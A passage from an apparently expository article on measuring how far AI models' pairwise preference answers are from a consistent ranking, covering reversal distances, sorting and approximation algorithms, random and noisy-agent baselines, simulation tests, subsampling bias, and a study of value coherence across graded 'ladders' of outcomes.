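Querying an AI model may take more resources than computing a ranking from its answers. Random-pivot sorting needs fewer queries because it compares each option only with the pivots of the groups it falls into, which takes about n log n comparisons on average for n options. For 200 options with coherent answers, this is about 1,560 of the 19,900 pairs.

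However, these comparisons cannot show any incoherence, because each involves a pivot and the final ranking always agrees with the answers about pivots. An experimenter who records only the comparisons made during the sort will therefore find a distance of zero for every model, including one that answers at random.

Measuring the ranking's fit requires a separate random sample of pairs. If the ranking contradicts 100 of the model's answers in a random sample of 1,000, it contradicts about 10% of answers over all pairs, with a standard error of about one percentage point. This estimates an upper bound on the reversal share with about 2,600 queries instead of 19,900. The program must not use the sampled answers to choose or improve the ranking, because it could then fit chance patterns in the sample and make the model look more coherent than it is.

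One could instead skip the sort, ask about random pairs and find the ranking that fits them best. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2010) shows that this gives only an additive guarantee. To keep the error within μn² contradictions, the number of sampled pairs has to be proportional to (n log n)/μ². For 200 options and μ = 0.01, an error of about 2% of the comparisons, this formula gives more than 10 million samples even before its constant factor. There are only 19,900 pairs, so the guarantee is useless at that size. Random samples are also likely to miss rare contradictions. If a single answer breaks an otherwise perfect ranking, a sample of 1,000 pairs has a 5% chance of including it.

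Ailon's solution is to choose later questions based on earlier answers. The method starts with random-pivot sorting, then looks for single moves that would improve the ranking. It estimates the gain from each move by sampling a few options at increasing distances from the option being moved, and draws new samples as the ranking changes.

The result is an ordered list of blocks. The best ranking that keeps this order contradicts at most a small percentage more answers than the best ranking overall. Random sampling works well within the large blocks because even the best ranking contradicts a substantial share of the answers there, so a small additive error is also small relative to that share. The total number of queries needed to find a ranking within a factor of 1 + ε of what the same solver would achieve with every answer is proportional to n times a power of log n and of log(1/ε). *Active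 Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (2011) slightly reduces this number.

Even with this guarantee, the experimenter has a good ranking but no direct count of its contradictions, so the random check is still necessary.

Showing the model several options at once also reduces the number of queries. In *Principled Zero-shot Ranking Agents with Tournament Graphs*, Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela use language models to sort search results this way. Each answer about k documents gives the order of k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and their method infers further pairs by transitivity. Across 14 benchmarks and five models, the method used about a seventh as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as pairwise methods of nearly the same quality.

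This is useful for getting a ranking but unsuitable for measuring incoherence. If a model replies with an ordered list, the pairs within that list can't form a cycle, and inferring an answer by transitivity assumes the property the experimenter wants to test. When cycles appear, Agrawal and colleagues merge the documents involved into one tier, which would put all five options of the A-to-E example in the same tier because of a single answer.

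### Very large graphs

A streaming algorithm reads the arrows one by one and has too little memory to store them all. *New Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Streaming Tournaments* (Ghosh and Kuchlous, 2024) proves that finding the exact distance in one pass takes memory proportional to n², which means storing essentially the whole graph. Sorting by wins needs only one counter per option. Ghosh and Kuchlous report that its factor of 5 is still the best known for a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the data once with memory roughly proportional to n, and they ask whether a better factor is possible.

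*An Efficient Semi-Streaming PTAS for Tournament Feedback Arc Set with Few Passes* (Baweja, Jia and Woodruff, 2021) gives an algorithm that approximates the distance to within any fixed percentage. It reads the data p times and uses memory of about n^(1+1/p) for n options, so more passes reduce the memory needed. The algorithm first sorts the options by wins. It then uses samples of arrows to estimate which moves of a single option would improve the ranking, and makes many of those moves at once.

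Memory is rarely the bottleneck in tests of AI models. A comparison graph with 100,000 options has about five billion arrows, which fit in 625 megabytes at one bit each. Collecting that many answers at 1,000 per second would take 58 days.

### Reporting an interval

When a full set of comparisons is too large for an exact method, the following procedure gives a range that is certain to contain the distance.

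1. Split the graph into groups of mutually reachable options, and treat each group separately.
2. Produce many starting rankings by sorting by wins with different tie-breaks, the greedy method and at least a hundred runs of random-pivot sorting.
3. Improve each ranking by single moves until none helps. Recount the contradictions of the best ranking from the original answers. This is the upper bound.
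4. Compute the lower bound from the win counts, then try to raise it with cycles that have no arrows in common or, if the solver can handle it, the linear relaxation. Keep the highest bound.
5. Add up the bounds of the groups. If the totals are equal, the distance is exact. Otherwise, report both.

Improving the lower bound is as important as improving the upper one. Suppose that, for 200 options in a single group, sorting by wins gives 2,900 contradictions and local improvement reduces this to 2,310. The win counts give a lower bound of 1,150, and the linear relaxation raises it to 1,720. The reversal share is then between 8.6% and 11.6%. Without the relaxation, the lower end would be 5.8%. The factor of 5 would give a lower bound of only 2,900/5 = 580, or 2.9%. This calculation uses the count from before local improvement because the proof limits the count for the sorted ranking.

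Intervals also prevent false comparisons between models. If a second model's share is between 10% and 14%, the intervals don't establish which model is more coherent, even though the first has the lower upper bound. Using the same heuristics for both doesn't solve this, since a heuristic may find a value close to the minimum on one graph and far above it on another. If the second interval were 12% to 15%, the first model's answers would certainly be closer to a ranking.

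The interval covers only the uncertainty in the computation. A second set of answers from the same model could give a different distance, so a report needs a separate estimate of that variation. If the experimenter publishes the answers and the best ranking found, a reader who finds a better one can lower the upper bound without querying the model again.

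## Judging whether a distance is large

Whether a reversal share is large depends on the number of options. With six options, a share of 13% is a distance of 2 out of 15 comparisons, and a model that tossed a coin for every answer would have a share that low or lower more than half the time. With 200 options, a coin-tossing model would almost never have a share close to 13%. Judging a share therefore requires a benchmark for the same number of options. This can be the largest possible distance, the average distance for random answers, or the distance that a coherent but error-prone model would produce.

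### The largest possible distance

The share never exceeds 50%, as the earlier comparison of a ranking with its reverse showed. *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament* (Erdős and Moon, 1965) gives a slightly lower limit. Some option always beats at least half of the others. Placing that option first, then repeating the process with the remaining options, produces a ranking that contradicts at most (n − 1)²/4 arrows, rounded down. For 50 options, that is 600 of the 1,225 arrows.

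Filling the ranking from both ends lowers the limit further. Take the options in random order. If an option beats more of the unplaced options than it loses to, give it the highest free place, and otherwise give it the lowest. Either way, the ranking agrees with at least half of that option's remaining comparisons. Zhou (2026), in *The optimal constant for minimum weight feedback arc sets in oriented graphs*, uses this method to prove that the share of a tournament is at most

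$$\frac12 - \frac{\sqrt2}{6\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

The limit is 46.6% for 50 options and 48.3% for 200. A single cyclic triad reaches it exactly, so the constant √2/6 is the best possible, but for most other numbers of options the largest possible distance is below the limit.

For up to 13 options, mathematicians have found the exact maximum. OEIS's *Minimal number of arcs whose reversal yields a transitive tournament*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the values:

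| Options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Share | 33% | 17% | 30% | 27% | 33% | 29% | 33% | 33% | 36% | 33% | 36% |

Dividing by the maximum gives a score from 0 to 1, but for small sets the score depends heavily on the number of options. A single cyclic triad among four options scores 1, and adding a fifth option that loses to all the others lowers the score to 1/3. The maximum can also be rare. For five options it is 3, and only 24 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers reach it. For large sets the exact maximum is unknown, so the score would depend on a bound that someone may later improve.

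### Random answers

With three options, two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so answering by coin toss gives an average distance of 0.25, or 8.3% of the three comparisons. With four options, 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers are rankings and the other 40 have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.625, or 10.4% of the six comparisons. The same method works for five and six options.

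| Options | Comparisons | Average distance | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.625 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.32 | 13.2% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.27 | 15.1% |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 440 | about 36% |
| 200 | 19,900 | about 8,330 | about 42% |

The last two rows use an approximation from Diamond, Kon and Raphael (2024), in *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for the Feedback Arc Set Problem in Random Graphs*. For tournaments it puts the average share at

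$$\frac12 - \frac12\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n-1}}.$$

They found this formula partly by chance and have no proof of it, but it closely matches averages from earlier experiments with random graphs of 20 or more options. Those experiments used heuristics, so the true averages may be slightly lower. The formula's estimates are too high for small sets. For six options, it gives 20%, while the exact figure is 15.1%.

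The average share rises towards one half as the number of options grows. Against any one ranking, the number of contradicted arrows is just the number of heads in N tosses, where N is the number of comparisons, and this is nearly always close to N/2. The nearest ranking is the best of n! rankings, so it does better than that, but n! is small compared with the odds against a very low count. In symbols,

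$$P(D \le k) \;\le\; n! \times P(\text{at most } k \text{ heads in } N \text{ tosses}).$$

Erdős and Moon used a counting argument of this kind to show that some tournaments need almost half their arrows reversed. Diamond and colleagues derive a usable lower limit from it. If coin tosses decide every preference among 50 options, the chance of a distance of 266 or less (about 22% of the pairs) is below one in a billion billion. With 200 options, the corresponding limit is about 6,700, or 34% of the pairs.

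The gap between the average distance and N/2 is of order n^(3/2). This exponent can be derived from the method of filling the ranking from both ends. If an option has k unplaced opponents and coin tosses decide the results, its wins and losses differ by about 0.8√k on average. Over all the options, these differences add up to a ranking that agrees with about 0.53n^(3/2) more arrows than it contradicts. It therefore contradicts about 0.27n^(3/2) fewer arrows than N/2, or about 750 fewer for 200 options.

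The best ranking saves more than this, but not by a higher power of n. According to the mathematician Raphael Yuster, Joel Spencer proved that every tournament allows a saving of order n^(3/2) and that some allow no saving of a higher order. Fernandez de la Vega's *On the maximum cardinality of a consistent set of arcs* (1983) simplified the second proof and improved its constant. Diamond and colleagues restate the result as a distance of at least N/2 − 1.73n^(3/2), with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. This limit is of little use for typical experiments, because it is only about 1 for 50 options and exceeds the limit from the counting argument only above roughly 160,000 options.

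Dividing a distance by the average distance for random answers gives a ratio that is 0 for answers that form a ranking and about 1 for answers chosen by coin toss. With six options, a distance of 2 has a ratio of 0.88. With 200 options, a distance of 2,653 is the same share of pairs but has a ratio of about 0.32. The ratio can exceed 1 because some sets of answers are less coherent than the average random set.

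When there are many options, even a slightly coherent model can be distinguished from one that answers by coin toss. Kunisky, Spielman and Yu (2024), in *Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments*, study an agent that has a hidden ranking of n options and answers each pair in line with it with probability 1/2 + γ. A simple statistic can distinguish this agent from a coin-tosser once γ is well above n^(−3/4), and no test can do so reliably when γ is smaller. Recovering the ranking even roughly takes a γ of about n^(−1/2). For 200 options, ignoring constant factors, the agent becomes detectable when it follows its ranking about 52% of the time, and the ranking becomes recoverable at about 57%. A model may therefore contradict its own ranking on nearly half of all pairs even when an experimenter can reject the coin-toss hypothesis.

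### A coherent agent that makes errors

A more demanding comparison is with an agent that has a coherent ranking but sometimes answers against it. Suppose the agent ranks A above B above C, and answers against that ranking on each pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs.

| Pairs answered wrongly | Result |
|---|---|
| A–B | ranking B, A, C |
| B–C | ranking A, C, B |
| A–C | cycle |
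| A–B and A–C | ranking B, C, A |
| A–C and B–C | ranking C, A, B |
| A–B and B–C | cycle |
| all three | ranking C, B, A |

A cycle appears if the agent gets only A–C wrong, or gets both of the other pairs wrong and A–C right. The expected distance is therefore

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

At e = 0.1, the formula gives 0.09, while the expected number of errors is 0.3. The reversal share is 3%, less than a third of the error rate. At e = 0.5, the formula gives 0.25, the same as for coin tosses.

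Errors that create no cycle turn one ranking into another. For example, a single error between neighbours in the ranking just swaps them, while one between options d places apart creates d − 1 cyclic triads, one for each option in between. A smaller share of errors therefore goes undetected in larger sets, because neighbours make up two thirds of the pairs among three options but only 1% among 200.

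The distance can't exceed the number of errors, since reversing every wrong answer restores the agent's hidden ranking. At a fixed error rate below one half, the two numbers become almost equal as the number of options, n, grows. Kunisky and colleagues cite an earlier result that the options' positions in the nearest ranking and the hidden one then differ by a total roughly proportional to n. The two rankings can't disagree on more pairs than that total, so the distance is smaller than the number of errors by at most a multiple of n, out of about n²/2 comparisons. For an agent with a 10% error rate, the expected distance is 3% of comparisons with three options, 4.2% with four and nearly 10% with several hundred.

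Consistent biases produce no cycles either. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI judge that always prefers longer answers. Its choices may be bad, but they form a ranking by length. In the paper's tests, AI judges that could also declare ties produced cycles in 5–9% of sets of four answers. Coin tosses without ties would produce cycles in 62.5% of such sets, while a coherent judge with a constant error rate of 2–3% would roughly match the observed figures. The researchers attribute the cycles mainly to random error, which is plausible at such low rates. But this conclusion depends on their noise model, and a judge with a few stable cycles could produce the same percentages. Distinguishing stable cycles from random error requires asking the judge to compare the same answers repeatedly.

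### When some pairs are harder than others

The formula e(1 − e) assumes the same error rate on every pair. Suppose the agent instead gets A–B and B–C wrong 5% of the time, but finds A and C hard to compare and gets that pair wrong 40% of the time. The chance of a cycle is then

$$0.95^2 \times 0.4 + 0.05^2 \times 0.6 = 0.36.$$

At the average error rate of 16.7%, the formula predicts only 0.14. An experimenter who used that rate would expect far fewer cycles than this agent produces and might conclude that its preferences are incoherent. Nearly all the cycles would also run in the same direction, A → B → C → A, which would look systematic.

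Birnbaum (2020) makes this argument about research on human choices in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*. He credits Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) with pointing out that unequal error rates can make coherent preferences look intransitive. He concludes that nobody can determine whether preferences are transitive without measuring the error rate of each choice.

Unequal error rates can also have the opposite effect. People make more errors when two options are close in value, and *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) describes this as one of the most robust regularities in psychology. If the same is true of a model, its errors fall mostly on neighbours in its ranking, where they are least likely to create cycles. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, with error rates of 20% on A–B and B–C and 2% on A–C. The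 chance of a cycle is 0.05, but applying the average error rate of 14% to all three pairs gives 0.12. A baseline that assumes a constant error rate would then overestimate how many cycles noise produces, and real cycles could be mistaken for noise.

Birnbaum's second warning concerns mixtures of preferences. Pooling coherent rankings can create a cycle in the majorities, as with the three wordings earlier, but it can also hide cycles. Suppose a third of respondents prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank X above Y above Z. X then beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each by two thirds to one third. The majority graph is coherent even though two thirds of the respondents have cyclic preferences. The same could happen with one AI model whose preferences differ between wordings or sessions, so it is worth keeping each complete round of answers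 together and computing its distance separately.

Birnbaum's true and error model uses repeated choices to estimate both the error rate for each pair and the share of people who truly hold each pattern of preferences, including cyclic ones. It can separate errors from true preferences because a cycle caused by random errors is unlikely to recur when the same person answers the same questions again.

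Birnbaum applied the model to an experiment in which 100 people chose between gambles from 11 sets of three, answering each question twice. In one set, X paid £14, £14 or £2 with equal probability, Y always paid £8, and Z paid £21, £6 or £6 with equal probability. Seventeen people chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z both times. The model estimated that 38% truly had these cyclic preferences, with a 95% interval of 24% to 59%. The estimate is higher than 17% because someone with a true cycle has to give all six answers without error to show it twice. Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, so allowing for errors removed some of the apparent incoherence but not all.

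Repeating a question helps identify the true preference only if people answer in line with it more often than not, as the true and error model assumes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that, if the noise is lopsided, an agent with coherent preferences can choose the worse option of a pair most of the time. More repeats would then only make the misleading majority clearer. They address this by using response times, since people decide faster when a choice is easy. Among the loops of options where this method could establish the preference on every pair, 19% in one dataset and 14% in another were genuinely cyclic. A language model's response time depends heavily on the length of its reply and the hardware it runs on, so the method probably doesn't carry over directly.

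### A simulation test

With repeated answers, an experimenter can test whether a distance is larger than errors alone would explain.

1. Estimate the error rate of each pair from the repeats.
2. Take a ranking nearest to the data as the preferences of a simulated coherent agent.
3. Simulate as many answers to each pair as the model gave, with each answer going against the ranking at that pair's error rate.
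4. Build the graph and compute its distance exactly as for the real data, with the same rule for ties, the same missing pairs and the same algorithm.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. If b of B simulated distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

A small p-value means this noisy agent would rarely produce a distance this large. It does not rule out every agent with a single ranking, because other patterns of noise are possible.

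Estimating each pair's error rate is the first step and the easiest to get wrong. The obvious estimate, the share of answers in the minority, is too low for near-ties. If a model answers a question at random six times, the minority share averages 34% instead of 50%. The simulated agent is then too reliable, so the test finds incoherence too often.

It is better to work from how often two answers to the same question disagree. If errors are independent, this happens with probability d = 2e(1 − e), which gives

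$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2d}}{2}.$$

When k of r answers are in the minority, k(r − k) of the r(r − 1)/2 pairs of answers disagree. The fraction of pairs that disagree is an estimate of d. If this estimate is above 1/2, e is set to 1/2.

The choice of estimate matters in the earlier four-option example, where the model gave six answers to each pair and the majority graph had a distance of 1. The cycle depended on a 4–2 majority for C over A. If the experimenter uses minority shares as error rates and leaves out ties, about 10% of simulated datasets contain a cycle. With the estimate from disagreements, about 30% do. The cycle is not good evidence of incoherence in either case. If the model had chosen C over A all six times, both estimates would give that pair an error rate of zero, and the simulated agent would almost never produce a cycle.

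An estimated error rate of zero is doubtful, though, because ten unanimous answers are compatible, at the 95% level, with any error rate up to 26%. One remedy is to estimate a shared error rate for each group of pairs with similar margins. Another is to draw a new error rate for each pair in every simulation, from the range compatible with that pair's answers.

If the question is repeated at a temperature of zero, the estimated error rates are close to zero and any cycle looks significant. Repeating it in different wordings gives a more realistic estimate. If the model answers consistently within each presentation order but differently between the two, it has a position bias. An independent error rate describes this bias badly, so the simulation should use a separate probability for each order.

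### Which intervals to report

A useful report on a set of comparisons gives the distance, the reversal share, the range of simulated distances for the coherent agent, and the average distance for random answers with the same number of options. If the distance is not exact, the report also gives its lower and upper bounds. An invented example for 50 options might read as follows.

| Quantity | Distance | Share |
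|---|---|---|
| Model's answers (lower and upper bounds) | 96 to 98 | 7.8% to 8.0% |
| Coherent agent with the same error rates (middle 95% of simulations) | 41 to 60 | 3.3% to 4.9% |
| Coin tosses (average) | about 440 | about 36% |

This model is much more coherent than one that chooses at random, but the kind of error simulated accounts for only about half of its distance. The rest might come from stable cycles or from noise that the simulation left out.

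The bootstrap is a common way to estimate how much the distance would change in a new round of questions. It draws new samples from the recorded answers, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time. Birnbaum's intervals come from 10,000 such samples. For a reversal distance, the bootstrap tends to give values that are too high, because each sample adds noise to answers that already contain some. If the majority graph is a ranking, for example, its distance is zero and resampling can only raise it. Collecting the answers in two or more complete rounds and reporting the distance for each is simpler and avoids this bias. Neither method measures the variation that comes from the choice of options.

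When comparing two models, the experimenter should run the simulation separately for each, because their error rates may differ. A model with a share of 8% and a simulated average of 7% shows little incoherence beyond its errors. Another model with a share of 5% and a simulated average of 1% has a smaller distance, but its errors explain much less of it.

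## How the distance depends on the options tested

Testing different options can change the distance far more than asking again about the same options, which may change it a little. The same pattern of preferences can give a reversal share of 0%, 2% or 33%, depending on which options an experimenter picks.

### Why small sets look more coherent on average

Adding an option never lowers the reversal distance. Deleting the new option from a nearest ranking of the larger set leaves a ranking of the original options. This shorter ranking contradicts only arrows that the longer one also contradicts, so the smaller set's distance can't be higher.

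Adding one option to a set of n raises the distance by at most n/2. Putting the new option first in the nearest ranking of the old ones contradicts every comparison it loses, and putting it last contradicts every comparison it wins. The new option has n comparisons in total, so at least one of these placements contradicts n/2 or fewer.

The reversal share can fall, however, because the new option also adds n comparisons. A cyclic triad has a share of 1/3, and adding a fourth option that loses to all three lowers it to 1/6.

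Averages behave more simply. If we draw random subsets of k options from a larger set, their average share never falls as k grows. To see why, take a set of m options with distance D and one of its nearest rankings, and use that same ranking, with the missing options deleted, for every subset of k options. Each contradicted arrow appears in a fraction k(k − 1)/(m(m − 1)) of the subsets, so

$$\text{average distance of the subsets} \;\le\; D \times \frac{k(k-1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

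Dividing both sides by k(k − 1)/2, the number of comparisons in each subset, gives the average share of the subsets on the left and the share of the larger set, D/(m(m − 1)/2), on the right. The inequality holds for every set of m options in a pool, so it also holds on average across those sets.

The subsets can have smaller distances than this because each is compared with its own nearest ranking. Two earlier examples with five options show both possibilities.

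| Options in each subset | 3 | 4 | 5 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order, except that E beats A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Circle in which each option beats the next two | 16.7% | 16.7% | 30% |

In the first example, any subset that contains A, E and at least one other option still needs one reversal. In the circle, dropping one option reduces the number of reversals needed from three to one. Coin-toss answers follow the same pattern, which is why, in the previous section, their average share rose with the number of options.

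Small tests therefore understate the full pool's share on average, though a single small test can overstate it. In the alphabetical example, testing only A, B and E gives a share of 33%.

### Copies of an option

Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the experimenter adds paraphrases of these options. The model treats each paraphrase like the original when comparing it with the other two options, and ranks paraphrases of the same option coherently.

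| Copies of A, B and C | Options | Comparisons | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 10, 1, 1 | 12 | 66 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 210 | 10 | 4.8% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 435 | 100 | 23% |

With ten copies of A, a ranking with C first, the copies of A next, and B last contradicts only B → C. That is one disagreement in 66 comparisons, 45 of which just compare copies of A with each other.

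With ten copies of each option, ranking the groups A, B, C contradicts the 100 arrows from C's copies to A's. No ranking contradicts fewer. If we number the copies in each group 0 to 9, then copy i of A, copy j of B and the copy of C numbered by the last digit of i + j form a cyclic triad. There are 100 such triads, no two share an arrow, and any ranking contradicts at least one arrow in each. Fox and Sudakov (2008), in *Unavoidable patterns*, prove that a large enough tournament contains this three-group pattern, with groups of any chosen size, if every ranking contradicts at least a given positive share of its arrows.

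Weights can undo the effect of copies. Each copy's weight is one divided by the number of copies in its group, and each arrow's weight is the product of its two options' weights. Comparisons within a group don't count. The arrows between any two groups then have a total weight of 1. In every row of the table the weighted distance is 1 out of 3, so the share is 33% again.

Leftover duplicates can also raise the distance, making a model look less coherent. If the model has no preference between paraphrases and picks one at random, comparisons among them add cycles. Six paraphrases of one option have an average distance of 2.27 when each choice is a coin toss, even if the model's other preferences form a perfect ranking.

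### Easy options and near-ties

Adding obviously good or bad options lowers the distance as a share of all comparisons without changing the distance itself. Suppose 20 options have a distance of 38, which is 20% of their 190 comparisons. Adding 20 options that any sensible ranking would put at the very top or bottom leaves the distance at 38 but raises the number of comparisons to 780, so the share falls to 4.9%. Adding 80 such options instead lowers the share to 0.8%.

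The same thing happens when every option belongs to some cycle but the pool covers a wide range of values. Fox and Sudakov describe a chain of three-group patterns in which every option in an earlier pattern beats every option in a later one. With ten patterns of 30 options each, the distances add up to 1,000 out of 44,850 comparisons, or 2.2%. Within each pattern, the share is 23%. A model could be very incoherent about every set of comparable options and still score 2% on the whole pool, because most pairs combine options from different sets.

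Near-ties usually raise the share. For example, a model might rank 50 options perfectly but find 50 others so close in value that it chooses among them by coin toss. If it always prefers the first 50 to the others, the average distance for all 100 options is about 440, or 9% of the pairs. The share is zero for the first 50 alone and about 36% for the others alone.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence from an AI judge in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare three AI models' responses to each instruction in a standard collection. They chose each trio of models by how far apart the three were on an existing leaderboard, and averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over both presentation orders.

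| The three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, non-transitive cases | GPT-3.5-Turbo, non-transitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best two close, third clearly worse | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Each row uses only one trio, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-4-Turbo across all trios from a group of 20 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows no such pattern, probably because it could rarely tell the responses apart. Presentation order affected its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Almost every pair may be a near-tie for a weak judge. Both judges are old models, and these percentages count trios rather than reversals, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

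The distance also depends on whether the options are individual responses or whole models. GPT-4-Turbo gave circular verdicts on individual responses, but when Xu and colleagues averaged its preferences over all instructions to compare the 20 models, they found no cycles, so the reversal distance was zero.

### Estimating the share of a large pool

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 options and the budget allows a test of 100. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the share of comparisons that a ranking contradicts, provided the ranking was fixed in advance. But the experimenter looks for the ranking that best fits the sample, and this ranking partly fits chance patterns, so small samples understate the share.

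Bei and Wu (2026), in *The Optimizer's Windfall*, study how large this kind of bias can be in problems where every variable takes one of a fixed number of labels, such as dividing a graph's points into two groups. When most pairs of variables matter, the bias in a random sample of q variables shrinks at least as fast as 1/√q. About 1/ε² sampled variables are enough to estimate the best score to within a fraction ε of its possible range, and no smaller power of 1/ε is enough in general.

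A ranking gives every option its own position, so the number of labels grows with the pool. To fix that number, we can cut the ranking into b equal blocks and count half a contradiction for each pair inside a block. Any block has an order that contradicts at most half of its pairs, so this score is never below the true share, and it exceeds it by less than 1/(2b). With 50 blocks, the error is below one percentage point. Results for a fixed number of labels therefore carry over to rankings with this small error. *Subsampling Mathematical Relaxations and Average-case Complexity* (2009) gives a sample size that grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. For a given accuracy, the sample size therefore doesn't depend on the size of the pool.

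These guarantees are too loose for ordinary tests. With the constant that Bei and Wu state, guaranteeing a bias below ten percentage points would require about 100,000 sampled options, even with only two labels. The rate is more informative than the constant. A very large pool could consist of equal numbers of copies of A, B and C, with A, B and C in a cycle.

| Options sampled | 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | Whole pool |
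|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share | 7.4% | about 17% | about 19% | about 20% | 22.2% |

Increasing the number of options from 30 to 300 cuts the bias to about a third, as the 1/√q rate predicts. The bias is much larger for coin-toss answers. Their average share rises from about 36% with 50 options towards 50% as the pool grows very large.

The result also varies between random samples. Replacing one of q sampled options changes the distance by at most (q − 1)/2, because removing an option never raises the distance and adding one raises it by at most that much. The share therefore changes by at most 1/q. For a large pool, by a standard inequality, the standard deviation between samples is then at most 1/(2√q), which is 7 percentage points for 50 options and 3.5 for 200. The actual spread should be much smaller if most options touch few contradicted arrows.

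An experimenter who has tested 200 random options can see some of the bias without more queries by drawing random subsets of 25, 50 and 100 of those options, computing the average share at each size, and plotting the results up to 200. If the curve is still rising at 200, the share for the whole pool is probably higher than the share measured in the test. If the curve is flat, the sample may be large enough, although a very slow rise could be hard to see.

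Random subsets give only a lower bound on the pool's share, and that bound holds on average, not for every sample. An upper bound requires a ranking of the whole pool. The earlier method, which sorts all the options and then checks the ranking on random pairs, gives an upper bound using about n log n queries. Together, the two methods put the pool's share in a range, with some sampling error at each end.

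### Testing for cycles with random triads

The smallest useful sample is three options. A cyclic triad has a share of 1/3 and any other triad has a share of 0, so the pool's share is at least a third of the proportion of triads that are cyclic. If 6% of 10,000 random triads are cyclic, the pool's share is at least about 2%. Testing those triads takes 30,000 comparisons in one presentation order, however large the pool is.

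The lower bound may be far below the true share. In the chain of ten patterns above, only 0.22% of triads are cyclic, which gives a lower bound of 0.07%, but the pool's true share is 2.2%.

Random triads are better at detecting incoherence than at measuring it. Property testing, a branch of computer science, studies how to detect a property from a small random sample. Fox and Sudakov prove that if a tournament of n options needs at least εn² reversals to become coherent, it contains at least cε²n³ cyclic triads, where c is a fixed positive number. So if the share of pairs that must be reversed stays the same as the pool grows, the proportion of cyclic triads cannot shrink to zero. *The Removal Lemma for Tournaments* (2017) contrasts this with undirected graphs, where the number of triangles can fall faster than any fixed power of ε.

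Fox and Sudakov did not try to find the best constant. Their proof guarantees only about one cyclic triad in 49,000 for a share of 10%, while in a chain of two patterns, with a share of 11%, one triad in 18 is cyclic. So if a few hundred random triads contain no cycle, the pool probably doesn't have a large share of that kind, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

### Why a hand-picked set is different

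All these estimates assume that the researcher chooses the tested options at random. *A Subsampling Theorem for Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Large Arity* (2026) likewise requires a uniformly random subset. If a researcher picks 50 options because they seem interesting, no formula relates the share for those 50 to the share for the other options the researcher might have picked.

In the chain of ten patterns, the share for the whole pool is 2.2%. A researcher who wants variety might test one option from each pattern and find a perfect ranking, while another researcher testing the same model might want comparable options, test one whole pattern, and find a share of 23%.

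Incoherence can be uneven in other tournaments too. According to *Large unavoidable subtournaments* (2015), a tournament with n options that needs at least εn² reversals either contains many more cyclic triads than Fox and Sudakov's minimum, or has a subset of at least an eighth of its options that is proportionally twice as far from a ranking. A search for cycles can find such a subset, and the share of comparisons that need reversing there is a poor guide to the share among the other options.

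The distance for a hand-picked set of options is a lower bound on the distance for the whole pool, because adding options never lowers the distance. But if 30 hand-picked options from a pool of 300 have a distance of 100, this proves only that the pool's distance is at least 100, or about 0.2% of its 44,850 pairs.

### Varying a statement step by step

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the options to see whether a model's preferences changed sensibly with them. They were responding to a 2025 claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that language models have coherent values, and that larger and more capable models have more coherent ones. Ajavi and colleagues say the earlier work tested preferences over a fixed set of outcomes and found that the preferences were stable, largely transitive and well described by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

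They object that one can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. A harder test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They started from the 510 outcomes in the earlier study and kept those with a property that could vary in degree. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each. The original was the fourth tier, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. People revised 35 of the 146 ladders, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked all of them in three ways:

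- It had to choose the better tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons.
- It judged whether each step changed only the intended property. The researchers dropped ladders with strong evidence of a flaw, but kept 115 for which the result was inconclusive.
- It had to put all seven tiers in exactly the intended order when it saw them shuffled.

One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The researchers then compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each presentation order. This took about 420,000 queries per model at a temperature of zero.

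Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per tier. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall from one tier to the next. For example, a curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 48%, because that is lower than the fourth.

Across 16 model configurations, the average was 59.5%, and individual results ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Six models ran both with and without reasoning before answering.

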